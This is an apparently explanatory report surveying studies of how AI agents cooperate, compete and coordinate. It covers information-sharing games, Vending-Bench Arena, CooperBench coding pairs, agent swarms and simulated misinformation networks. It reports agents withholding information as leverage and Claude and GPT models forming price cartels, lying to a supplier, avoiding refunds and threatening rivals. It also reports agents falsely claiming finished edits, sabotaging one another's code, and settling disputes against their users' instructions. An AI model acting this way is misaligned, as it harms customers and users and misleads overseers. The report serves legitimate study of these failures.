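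Suppose traffic moves at 30 km/h on the north road and 40 km/h on the south road. Two honest scouts report 30 for the north road and the liar reports 90. A listener that averages the reports gets 50 and takes the north road. A listener that notices the contradiction can discard the 90, take the south road, and treat that scout's later reports with suspicion.

Anthropic compared the models with a rule that accepts every report and a rule that ignores the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% correct, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models recovered more of the accuracy gap between the two rules.

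### Why more trust does not fix both

In both tests, one agent reports something that goes against what the others seem to believe. The group should usually accept the report in the hidden-profile test, but the listener should reject it in the scout test. Making agents more trusting in general would help groups use private facts, but it would also make lies more effective.

A simple model shows the problem. Suppose an agent accepts a claim of this kind with probability t, whoever makes it, and a share h of such claims is true. The agent is then right with probability:

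h × t + (1 − h) × (1 − t)

If half the claims are true, the agent's score is 50% whatever the value of t. Raising t from 0.3 to 0.9 makes the agent accept 90% of both true claims and lies, instead of 30%. If 80% of the claims are true, complete trust gives the best score, but the agent then believes every lie. To score higher, it has to accept true claims more often than false ones.

The medical-question experiment described earlier shows how hard that is. Full reasoning made agents far more likely to accept right answers, but also wrong ones. The difference between the two acceptance rates rose only from 19 to 22 percentage points, so the agents had become much more trusting but only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

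Trust also cannot help when nobody mentions a fact, which was the main problem for the GPT-4.1 groups on HiddenBench. Trust matters more when an agent shares its fact after the others have settled on an answer.

An agent can do well on both tests if it distinguishes claims that others contradict from claims that they merely cannot confirm. The lying scout contradicts other scouts who saw the same road. The agent that knows about Birch Lane's new roof doesn't dispute anyone's facts, since the roof can be new and Ash Road can still be cheaper. Mythos 5 scored well on both tests, so doing well on one does not require doing worse on the other.

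This distinction fails if a dishonest agent invents a private fact that no one else can check. The group then needs other evidence, such as an inspection of the roof or a record of how often that agent has been right. Anthropic points out that people have courts, peer review and reputations to deal with this problem, while agents usually enter a conversation with no reputation to lose or colleagues who remember them.

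## Free help, price fixing and the willingness to cooperate

Most groups in the hidden-profile tests failed because nobody mentioned a decisive fact. Those tests do not show whether an agent would share a fact when another agent asks for it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this with a game in which agents lose nothing by helping.

### A game in which helping is free

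Ten agents work at an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Between them they hold 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces. An agent that has all four can submit the task for $10,000 and then receives a new task.

A public directory lists who holds each piece. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send them and submit tasks as often as it likes. Sending a piece neither harms nor benefits the sender, which keeps its own copy and earns only from the tasks it submits. But every agent's prompt includes instructions to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate, so an agent that follows them will answer every request.

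With perfect play, a task takes two rounds. The agent asks for the missing pieces in one round, the holders send them, and the agent submits the task in the next. Ten agents with two tasks each can therefore complete 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in the whole game. A program that played this way averaged 204, because copies of the pieces spread during the game and agents sometimes already had the ones a new task needed.

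All ten agents in a game used the same model, and each model played five games. The table shows the average number of tasks completed, then three scores as percentages of perfect play. The last two columns come from versions of the game in which software did part of the work.

| Model | Tasks | Normal game (%) | Requests automated (%) | Replies automated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
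| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

### Unable or unwilling

When requests were automated, the software asked every holder for every missing piece, and the agents decided whether to send it. A low score in this version suggests unwillingness to help. When replies were automated, the software answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask for pieces and submit tasks. A low score in this version suggests a lack of ability.

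Gemini 2.5 Flash did well in the first version and badly in the second, so its agents shared what they had but were poor at asking for what they needed. OpenAI's o3 showed the opposite pattern. Its agents played almost perfectly when they could count on replies but completed few tasks when they depended on one another.

Even partial withholding often delays a task, because each task needs four pieces. When requests were automated, GPT-5-mini agents answered 65% of them. If each of four requests has a 65% chance of an answer, all four pieces arrive together only 18% of the time (0.65⁴), although the agent can ask again in the next round.

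Yadav and colleagues also searched the agents' private notes from each round for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's notes, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip". Such notes may be rationalisations of a choice rather than its cause, but together with the scores they are good evidence that o3 agents withheld information on purpose.

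The game has no market, so Yadav and colleagues treat this bargaining as the agents' own invention. However, the prompt may have suggested a contest, because it defined success in dollars and showed every agent a board with the others' earnings.

The evidence that o3-mini is unwilling to cooperate is much weaker, although Yadav and colleagues also class it that way. Its agents answered 94.6% of requests in the normal game, and only 0.1% of their notes mentioned withholding or leverage. Their score fell from 50% to 17% when the software made the requests, even though good requests should help a team. The number of requests may explain the drop. At the start, each agent lacks about seven of the eight pieces it needs, so automation produces around 70 requests per round. With requests automated, o3-mini agents also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they had every piece, compared with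 95% in the normal game. Refusing to share cannot explain these missed submissions, so the automated version does not measure willingness alone.

### Three remedies

The first remedy kept the general goal and added explicit instructions to request everything needed, send what others requested, and submit as soon as possible. The second gave the sender a $1,000 bonus for each piece it shared. The third hid the earnings board and public system messages. The table shows the number of tasks completed.

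| Model | Normal game | Explicit instructions | Bonus for sharing | Less visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 | 162.8 | 161.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 | 125.8 | 112.2 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 | 123.0 | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 166.4 | 137.3 | 118.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 | 137.3 | 117.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 64.4 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 100.0 | 42.0 |
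| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 | 14.2 | 25.2 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that instructions help agents that lack ability, while a bonus helps those that lack willingness. This fits o3, which nearly tripled its output with the bonus. But GPT-5-mini gained more from instructions than from the bonus, even though its 95% score with automated replies showed that it had the ability. Perhaps its agents had not understood that cooperating meant sending information without a trade. If so, telling agents exactly what cooperation requires is an easy fix to try before offering them a bonus.

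Hiding the earnings board had mixed effects. The intervention also deleted the agents' private notes from earlier rounds, so it is not a clean test of whether comparing themselves with others made the agents competitive.

### What eight models can show

Across the eight models, general capability explained almost none of the variation in tasks completed (R² = 0.025). Yadav and colleagues measured capability by Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on people's votes for the better of two chatbot answers.

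An R² of 0.025 corresponds to a correlation of 0.16. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with capable models being much better or much worse at this game. The correlation would have to be at least about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The number of tasks completed also mixes ability with willingness, so even a clear result would not show how willingness relates to capability.

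The results do support the narrower claim that a capable model can still do badly here. Users generally rated o3 above o3-mini, but o3's agents completed a third as many tasks. In games of 10 and 30 rounds, o3 also did badly, reaching 15% and 25% of perfect play.

Some of the other rankings are less stable. DeepSeek-R1 reached 76% of perfect play in 10 rounds, 46% in 20 and 68% in 30. With 20 agents instead of 10, its score fell to 20%. A single version of the game is not enough to rank the models in the middle of the table.

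All eight models date from 2025, and none is among the strongest today. The closest evidence on newer models comes from an Anthropic test in August 2026 that gave coding agents conflicting instructions. Nearly all groups of Mythos 5 agents eventually agreed on a truce, unlike most groups of older Claude models. But agents using the Mythos models often locked the others out first, and Anthropic concludes that greater capability alone does not make a model more considerate. Because the agents' goals conflicted, the test does not show whether newer models would share freely when helping puts them at no disadvantage.

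### Finding the condition that failed

Automating one side of an exchange works well in a simple game, but many joint tasks have no neat division between asking and replying. In COOP², Yang and colleagues define cooperation as the process by which agents communicate, plan, revise and act so that they jointly meet a task's conditions. They use four kinds of condition, which can be illustrated with two robots that have to lift a beam:

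- **Temporal:** both robots lift at the same moment.
- **Spatial:** each robot stands at its own end of the beam.
- **Participation:** the robots are strong enough together.
- **Dependency:** they already have the tool they need to grip the beam.

Software can check each condition separately. If the robots are in place but lift at different times, the evaluator knows that timing was the problem. COOP² also records plans and messages on the same timeline as physical actions, so the evaluator can see whether the robots ever agreed on a time to lift.

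A program decides when to open the temporary channel described earlier. It groups the agents by the task they intend to do and uses simple hand-written rules to estimate how likely each group is to meet each condition. Talking also takes time in these tests, so agents that talk for too long have less time to finish their tasks.

COOP² is better at locating a failure than at explaining the motive for it. For example, a robot that never arrives may have misread the plan or preferred another task. COOP² also assumes that meeting a task's conditions is desirable, but four agents whose task is to fix a price could meet all of them.

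### Sellers that agree on a price

In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods they had bought at the same wholesale price. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit. Economists call this a Bertrand game. Customers buy from the cheapest seller, so in theory sellers keep undercutting one another until the price is close to cost.

When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". After Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

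Agents in the second condition could still communicate through the listings board, so removing private messages may not be enough to prevent collusion. Equal prices are weak evidence of collusion on their own, though, because competition would also push identical sellers towards the same price. How far the price settles above cost is better evidence. Anthropic describes the outcome as collusion but does not give the price levels.

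In another Anthropic experiment, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to one another. In each round, a player either cooperates or defects. Suppose two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects alone earns 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Over ten rounds, two players who always cooperate earn 30 points each. If one of them defects only in the last round, that player earns 32. But if both defect from the sixth round on, they earn only 20 each.

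Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Agents built on the same model with similar instructions tend to make the same choice, so a move that works only if others don't make it will often fail. In a writing workshop, several agents independently gave their first story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When agents had to share a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

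Price setting is also a prisoner's dilemma for the sellers, in which cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means cutting it. The sellers do best if they all cooperate, but their customers do best if all the sellers defect.

### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI models in business simulations, runs a benchmark called Vending-Bench 2. A model manages a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

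Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel there in February 2026 and recruited all three of its competitors, according to a summary by Claude World. The model also falsely told a supplier that it bought from no one else, and got a 40% discount. It avoided paying refunds to customers and listed this among its successes at the end of the year.

Success in the Arena does not require such methods. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in April 2026 using what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described as clean tactics. Altman has an interest in making GPT-5.5 look good.

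Opus 4.8, released in May, behaved better but still fixed prices. In one case in Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model considered whether anyone would report it, decided that the simulation allowed collusion, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It often threatened competitors with a price war if they abandoned the agreed price. When it declined to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more often given ethical reasons.

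Fable 5 followed in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it was the only model to propose price fixing when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the results suggest that the models differ but do not establish it.

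In July, GPT-5.6 Sol competed against Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes.

That one cent can greatly increase a seller's profit, because customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest drink. Suppose the three machines sell 300 bottles in total. If all charge $2.15, each sells 100 and earns $65. If Sol alone charges $2.14 and gets every sale, it earns $192. Breaking the agreement hurts the other sellers but saves each customer only a cent, unless the others respond with larger cuts.

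Sol won that contest with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Some reports, including Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), instead credit Opus 5 with the highest balance, $11,182. That figure is its average score in the single-player version, which has no rival agents to collude with.

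All of this happened in simulations, and Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in one. A model may collude more than it would in a real shop if it believes no real customer is affected, or less if it expects a penalty built into the simulation.

### The explanation from training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 attributes part of the earlier misconduct to Opus 4.7's training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had unintentionally contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, and left it out for Opus 4.8.

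The change reduced Opus 4.8's earnings. In the single-player benchmark, with reasoning effort set to maximum, it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers and accepted prices about twice as high. Training may not explain the whole drop, because Opus 4.8 earned $5,787 at a lower effort setting. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's memory and made it forget more.

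Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since practice at defeating hostile agents could easily teach a model to treat every agent as an opponent. But the two models may differ in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of this training. After Anthropic removed the training, Andon Labs no longer found lies about refunds, but it did find price fixing and threats of price wars. Anderson therefore overstates the change in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* by writing that the lies, cartels and threats disappeared.

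Anderson argues more broadly that each way of training agents together has its own risk. Rewarding a whole team may make agents so ready to follow others that they collude. Rewarding each agent for its contribution may lead agents to exaggerate their part or hide useful work from their teammates. Direct competition may teach them to exploit others. A developer that uses training to fix one of these problems may make another worse.

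### What developers publish

System cards are the reports that developers publish with new models. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that the only multi-agent tests in them were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. Anderson overlooked the Opus 4.8 card, which had already compared single agents with teams on web research and rebuilding software.

In the software test, three agents with equal tools and a messaging function worked on 166 programs. They reached a score of 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast as a single agent, but used more tokens, and the final scores were almost the same. All the agents had the same goal and could read the full task. The test therefore measures cooperative capability, particularly speed, but provides little evidence about willingness to cooperate when interests differ.

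Even published results on willingness can be incomplete. The Opus 4.8 card reports that Andon Labs found no clear instances of the kind of misconduct described in earlier cards, but Andon Labs' post of the same day describes cartels. The card refers to the single-player benchmark, which may explain the difference, but someone who reads only the card would not learn that the model still fixed prices.

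### Whose gain counts

Suppose three sellers with vending machines sell a total of 300 bottles, which cost them $1.50 each. Competition holds the price at $1.60, so their joint profit is $30. If they then agree to charge $2.15 and sell the same number, their joint profit rises to $195.

A test that adds up the agents' earnings, as the information-sharing game does, would record a more than sixfold improvement in cooperation. But the extra $165 comes entirely from the customers. If the test counts their losses too, the net gain is zero, or negative if some people go without a drink because of the higher price.

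A cooperation score is therefore hard to interpret unless the test states whose interests count. These should include the interests of the agents' owners, who may gain from a cartel but also face legal penalties for it. Vending-Bench Arena ranks models by bank balance alone, so a successful cartel improves a model's rank. Evaluators have to read the agents' messages to find the cartel. The same problem arises with agents that work together to commit fraud.

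One solution is to test the same model in two situations. In the first, another agent asks for information that helps a shared project and harms nobody. In the second, a competitor that wants to fix prices asks for next month's prices. A model that answers 95% of requests in both situations is merely compliant, while one that answers 95% in the first and 5% in the second can tell when its help would harm others.

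## Coding agents that share a codebase

Two programmers can each ask a coding agent for a sensible change to the same program and end up with a program that doesn't work. Neither agent gains by withholding help, so this setting mainly tests cooperative capability. Scoring is also easy, because software can merge the two changes and test the result.

### How CooperBench works

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source code libraries. Each task consists of two features (additions or repairs) for the same version of a library. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines in one or two files. Human programmers showed that the features are compatible by writing a joint solution for each group of features, and each joint solution passes every test. But in 77% of the tasks, the programmers' separate solutions for the two features conflict.

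Each agent receives one feature and works on its own copy of the code. It cannot see the other agent's feature or edits, but it can send a message at any time, and the message appears in the other agent's next prompt. The instructions explain that a program will merge the two sets of changes and tell the agents to agree on who edits which lines. Each agent can take up to 100 actions.

Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, tries to combine the two agents' changes. If both agents changed the same lines, Git reports a conflict, and the test software tries keeping both versions of those lines. It passes any remaining conflicts to a small language model trained to resolve trivial ones. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

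### One agent did better than two

The single agent builds both features itself, and its score serves as the upper reference point for the pairs. Khatua and colleagues also ran pairs that could not send messages, as a baseline for measuring the effect of communication. The table shows the percentage of tasks that succeeded in January 2026.

| Model | One agent | Two, silent | Two, with messages | Share of headroom |
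|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1 | 27.3 | 25.9 | −7% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2 | 14.9 | 14.0 | −4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6 | 14.7 | 13.3 | −20% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 42% |

Across the five models, pairs of agents that could message each other succeeded on 46% fewer tasks than single agents, although each pair had twice as many actions. Messages recovered none of this loss for the four stronger models and 42% of it for the weakest, which amounts to only eight extra tasks.

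Neither poor coding nor splitting the work explains the gap. In the October 2026 version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues looked at tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone, and the best models still failed about half of them as pairs. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten.

A smaller test with 46 tasks increased the number of agents. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this fall could occur because each extra agent adds a feature that can fail. If features fail independently, the two-agent result implies that each works about 83% of the time, so all three would work 57% of the time and all four 47%. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that agents in larger groups also interfered with each other more.

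### Agreeing on where but not on what

The agents talked a lot. Messages took up as much as 20% of their steps, split about evenly between plans, questions and progress updates.

Messages helped paired agents avoid editing the same lines. When Git alone merged their work, GPT-5's success rate rose from 13.9% without messages to 20.4% with them. When the test software could also keep both versions of conflicting lines, the rate was 26.7% without messages and 26.6% with them, so the messages had mostly prevented problems that a simple program could fix.

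One failed task shows what the messages left out. Two agents each had to add an option to "groupby", a function in the code library Jinja that can sort a list of users into groups by city. One option controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities, which by default they should not. The other lists the groups in reverse order. Both options belong in the same line of code, which defines the function's inputs.

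The agents exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about files, line numbers and who would edit first. They agreed on where to write but not on what the code should do. To avoid a conflict, the second agent put both options into its own version, but it reported a default that treated "CA" and "ca" as different. The first agent had mentioned the correct default earlier but did not notice the mistake.

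Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and sorted them by cause:

- **Wrong expectations (42%):** An agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist.
- **Broken commitments (32%):** An agent promised a change, sometimes reported it as finished, and never made it.
- **Poor communication (26%):** An agent left a direct question unanswered, for example, or gave too little information.

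Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warned its partner that there would be a conflict if both of them added the first agent's part of the code. The partner replied that it would add "the COMPLETE section", including that part. The partner's version was wrong and ended up in the merged program, so the tests failed.

Successful communication tended to be early and specific. When the first turn included a plan, 29% of pairs ran into a merge conflict, compared with 52% of other pairs. This is a correlation, and work that is easier to divide may also be easier to plan. But the difference held at most levels of difficulty, which makes that explanation less likely.

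### Newer models with shared files

In May 2026 the benchmark's developers reran it with GPT-5.5 and gave some pairs of agents ways to work together beyond messaging. Some could exchange code through a shared Git repository. Others worked as a team of a lead agent and a member, with a shared folder and task list. The lead combined the two features before submitting them.

CooperBench's *team harness ablation report* covers 50 tasks, and CooperBench (2026) covers the full set. *Relic* (2026) later checked the tasks and found between 111 and 183 of the 652 invalid, depending on how strict the standard was. The table's last column leaves out all 183. "Protocol" in the table means an extra set of rules for how the lead and the member make and answer requests.

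| GPT-5.5 set-up | 50 tasks (%) | All tasks (%) | Valid tasks only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, messages only | 26 | – | – |
| Two agents, shared Git | 56 | 51 | 59 |
| One agent | 48 | 56 | 66 |
| Lead and member | 62 | 61 | – |
| Lead and member, no protocol | 70 | 62 | 74 |

With messages only, GPT-5.5 pairs did no better than GPT-5 pairs did in January, although the agent software and the sample of tasks were different. Access to each other's code made a much larger difference. When the developers removed the team's shared folder, successes fell from 31 to 15 out of 50, and without the task list they fell to 20, both below the single agent's 24. The extra protocol did not help, because the lead spent turns reminding the member to mark tasks as done.

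The 50-task results are too noisy to rank set-ups that score close together. Pairs with shared Git beat the single agent 28 to 24 in one run on this set but lost 25 to 27 in another, and the single agent was also ahead on the full set. The advantage of having a lead agent is more reliable, since it appears on the full set and remains after invalid tasks are removed.

However, the comparison did not hold the token budget equal, because the software recorded no token counts. The lead typically worked for another two minutes after the member had finished, about as long as the member had worked in total. Some of the team's advantage over a single agent may come from this extra work. The team was also slower, with a median of 4 minutes 23 seconds per task compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds for one agent.

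In 32% of the pairs with shared Git, both agents submitted identical code. This can mean that both agents had combined the features correctly, but CooperBench treats it as a failure in which the agents copied each other and lost one of the features. That cannot be true of all these pairs. Only 13% of pairs merged cleanly, yet 51% passed, so many pairs with identical or conflicting code must have passed.

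### Requests from people who don't know of each other

Agents in CooperBench are told that they have a partner. In a large company, though, two people may ask for changes to the same code without knowing about each other. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues tested this situation in November 2026 in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*.

In the contradictory tasks, the changes conflict in the code, but a careful programmer could reconcile them. For example, one person wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, another wants the option of descending order, and each agent rewrites the same sorting command differently. In the complementary tasks, the changes have to work together. If one agent writes a function that returns a list and the other agent's code treats the result as a dictionary, the merge succeeds but the program fails.

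The table shows success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. The cost is for the contradictory tasks, as a multiple of the cost for a single agent given both requests.

| Set-up | Contradictory (%) | Complementary (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 | 1.00 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 1.17 |
| Two at once, aware but silent | 26 | 60 | 1.14 |
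| Two at once, with messages | 20 | 63 | 1.42 |
| Two at once, told to agree on each change | 22 | 71 | 1.63 |
| Two at once, with messages and both requests | 56 | 83 | 2.74 |
| One after the other | 54 | 77 | 1.18 |

On contradictory tasks, agents that could send messages did slightly worse than agents that only knew about each other, but the difference was only three tasks. The best version of messaging gave each agent its own inbox. It reached success rates of 32% and 77%, but cost more than twice as much as a single agent on contradictory tasks. Six combinations of open-weight models and agent software showed the same general pattern. On average, their success rate on contradictory tasks fell from 60% with one agent to 19% with two that were unaware of each other.

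Agents usually discussed the right things, but too late. In 88% of contradictory tasks they talked about the code they were both changing, and in 59% they reached a concrete agreement. But they left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. This is partly because the design required agents to check for messages themselves. CooperBench put messages straight into the prompt, and talking still did not raise success there.

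Mediratta and colleagues conclude that agents know what to discuss but are poor at acting on it. The results also suggest that the agents lacked information, because success on contradictory tasks rose from 20% to 56% when each agent received the other's full request. The two requests together specify what the finished code has to do, whereas a partner's messages may cover only the line in dispute. An agent with both requests can also do the whole job alone, and in 15% of these conversations one agent did so while the other withdrew, so the rise does not come entirely from better cooperation.

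Having the agents work one after the other was nearly as good and much cheaper. The second agent could read the first agent's finished code instead of relying on a description. It still overwrote the first agent's work in 23% of handovers on contradictory tasks. This happened more when agents could see who had made each edit. They often treated another agent's edits as a failed attempt at their own task and replaced them. Working in sequence also becomes impractical when hundreds of people send requests at once.

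Assigning each agent its own area of the code in advance may work better than warning agents about conflicts after they have started. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (October 2026) compared the two methods and found that assigning areas did better in every scenario, while a vague warning worked about as well as no warning. The planner must accurately predict which files each task will touch, and the agents must stay within their areas.

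Mediratta and colleagues selected only tasks that need coordination, so the tasks measure how well agents handle a conflict, not how often one arises in ordinary work.

### Building a game with up to 80 agents

For its August 2026 report, Anthropic gave much larger groups, swarms of 10 to 80 agents, 12 hours to build a complete text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. These agents depended heavily on one another's work, unlike agents that search separate pieces of code for security flaws.

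Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with three sets of instructions. One told the agents to form teams, another named the teams to form, and the third put one agent in charge as chief executive. The instructions made little difference, whereas Kim and colleagues found that team structure had large effects on financial analysis and planning. Every version of the game was bad, with confusing controls and a pace that did not suit human players.

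Because the games were all poor, Anthropic used two measures to examine how the agents had worked together. The first is the share of pull requests (proposals to add a set of changes to the main version of the code) that the agents merged. The second, code sharing, is how much an agent works on files that others also write. It is calculated by averaging the proportion of each file written by other agents, with more weight given to files in which the agent wrote a larger part.

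Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another. Others wrote 10% of the first and 90% of the second, so the agent's score is:

(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18

A plain average would give 0.50. The weighting stops an agent from looking collaborative just because it made a small edit to someone else's file. An agent that only works on its own files scores zero.

Either measure can be misleading on its own. If 80 agents each edit only their own file, they can merge every pull request without cooperating. If all 80 edit the same file and their changes conflict, code sharing is high but few pull requests get merged.

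Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files, but their pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. In the largest swarms they opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few. The share of pull requests they merged fell steeply as the swarms grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their pull requests, but mainly because the typical agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their changes.

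This makes Sonnet 5 the best of the five at working on shared code, although code sharing was low for every model. Dividing a program into separately owned files is still a sensible way to organise work if the parts fit together, but neither measure tests whether they do. CooperBench would fail a pair whose changes merged but did not work, while Anthropic's merged share would count those changes as a success. Sonnet 5's better teamwork did not produce a good game.

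### When every agent has the same idea

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started at the same moment. Eighteen of them created branches (separate lines of work in the repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop", which is a reasonable name for a first playable version of a game.

A forum is little help at that point because nobody has posted anything yet, but a rule for claiming work can help more. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) describes a system in which coding agents record which task they are taking before they begin. The system cut the share of completed work that duplicated a teammate's from 78% to zero, and the number of different tasks finished per round more than tripled. The system's developers ran this test themselves in a controlled setting, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary projects.

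Agents making identical choices also flooded the job queue described earlier, by setting up programs that requested a place 30 times a second.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, such as a limit on how often each may make requests. Whether this works would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. An agent that broke the agreement could get its own jobs through faster, just as a seller can gain by undercutting a cartel.

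### Instructions that cannot all be followed

The features in CooperBench are compatible, so a good enough pair of agents can always deliver both. Anthropic also tested a case where the agents could not all succeed. Three agents running the same model each had to convert the same server program into a different programming language. They had four hours, and none knew about the others at first.

Agents running on every model quickly concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another's work while protecting their own. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them by outcome. In a settlement by force, one agent shut the others out. In a settlement by passivity, all but one gave up. In a truce, all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining episodes never settled.

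Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes, and Sonnet 5 agents had the next-highest rate. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unresolved, with dozens of unresolved conflicts for each model. Most conflicts between Opus 4.8 agents or between Mythos 5 agents ended within two hours. In some episodes, Mythos 5 agents reversed an earlier lockout before agreeing on a truce.

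Many truces began when an agent realised that the others were following different instructions and were not hostile. The agents then apologised in notes or change descriptions, removed the harmful code and asked a human to decide. That is probably the best available outcome, since only the people who gave the instructions can say which language they want. But an agent that recognised the conflicting instructions at the start could ask a human without first sabotaging the other agents' work.

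Agents can also reach a truce without consulting their users. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The other two accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions. Anthropic classifies this as a truce, although the decision belonged to the three users.

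## Simulated groups that spread misinformation and commit fraud

The coding agents that sabotaged one another did so because their instructions conflicted. Other researchers have prompted groups of agents to do harm, to find out how much cooperation adds to the damage. In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (July 2025), Ren, Xie and colleagues placed 100 such agents among 900 ordinary ones on a simulated social network and varied how the harmful agents worked together.

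### The simulated platform

The network ran on OASIS, an open-source simulator of sites such as Twitter. At each time step, a recommendation system shows agents a selection of posts, which they can like, repost, comment on or ignore. Each ordinary agent has an age, a gender and a personality, and is prompted to act in character. About 2% of agents act in each step, on average two harmful agents and 18 ordinary ones. Most runs used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

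The harmful agents start with false stories and are prompted to get as many users as possible to see, like and repost them. They act no more often than ordinary agents and cannot alter the recommendation system. Harm is measured only by what ordinary agents do with the group's posts, so the group cannot raise its score directly by liking its own posts.

Ren and colleagues also simulated an online shop where dishonest sellers had partners who posed as buyers. These partners gave high ratings to the dishonest sellers' goods and low ratings to honest sellers' goods. In this simulation, the researchers measured the dishonest sellers' sales and profits.

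### With and without a leader

In the centralised groups, a leader tracked the group's progress and assigned tasks. In the decentralised groups, each agent could see which posts came from its partners and decided for itself whether to support them.

The groups without a leader did more harm in both settings. Ren and colleagues attribute this to independent agents trying more approaches, while members under one leader came to behave alike. Another possible explanation is that the leader was weak, since a model as small as Qwen2.5-7B would struggle to plan for 100 agents.

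False posts don't have to fit together into one answer, so a group that spreads them loses little by having no coordinator. An orchestrator helped most in Kim and colleagues' financial analysis test, where the findings had to be combined.

### Passing on what worked

The harmful agents learned from experience in three steps:

1. **Record.** The software stores what each agent did and how the posts fared afterwards. All members also see a shared record of the group's progress.
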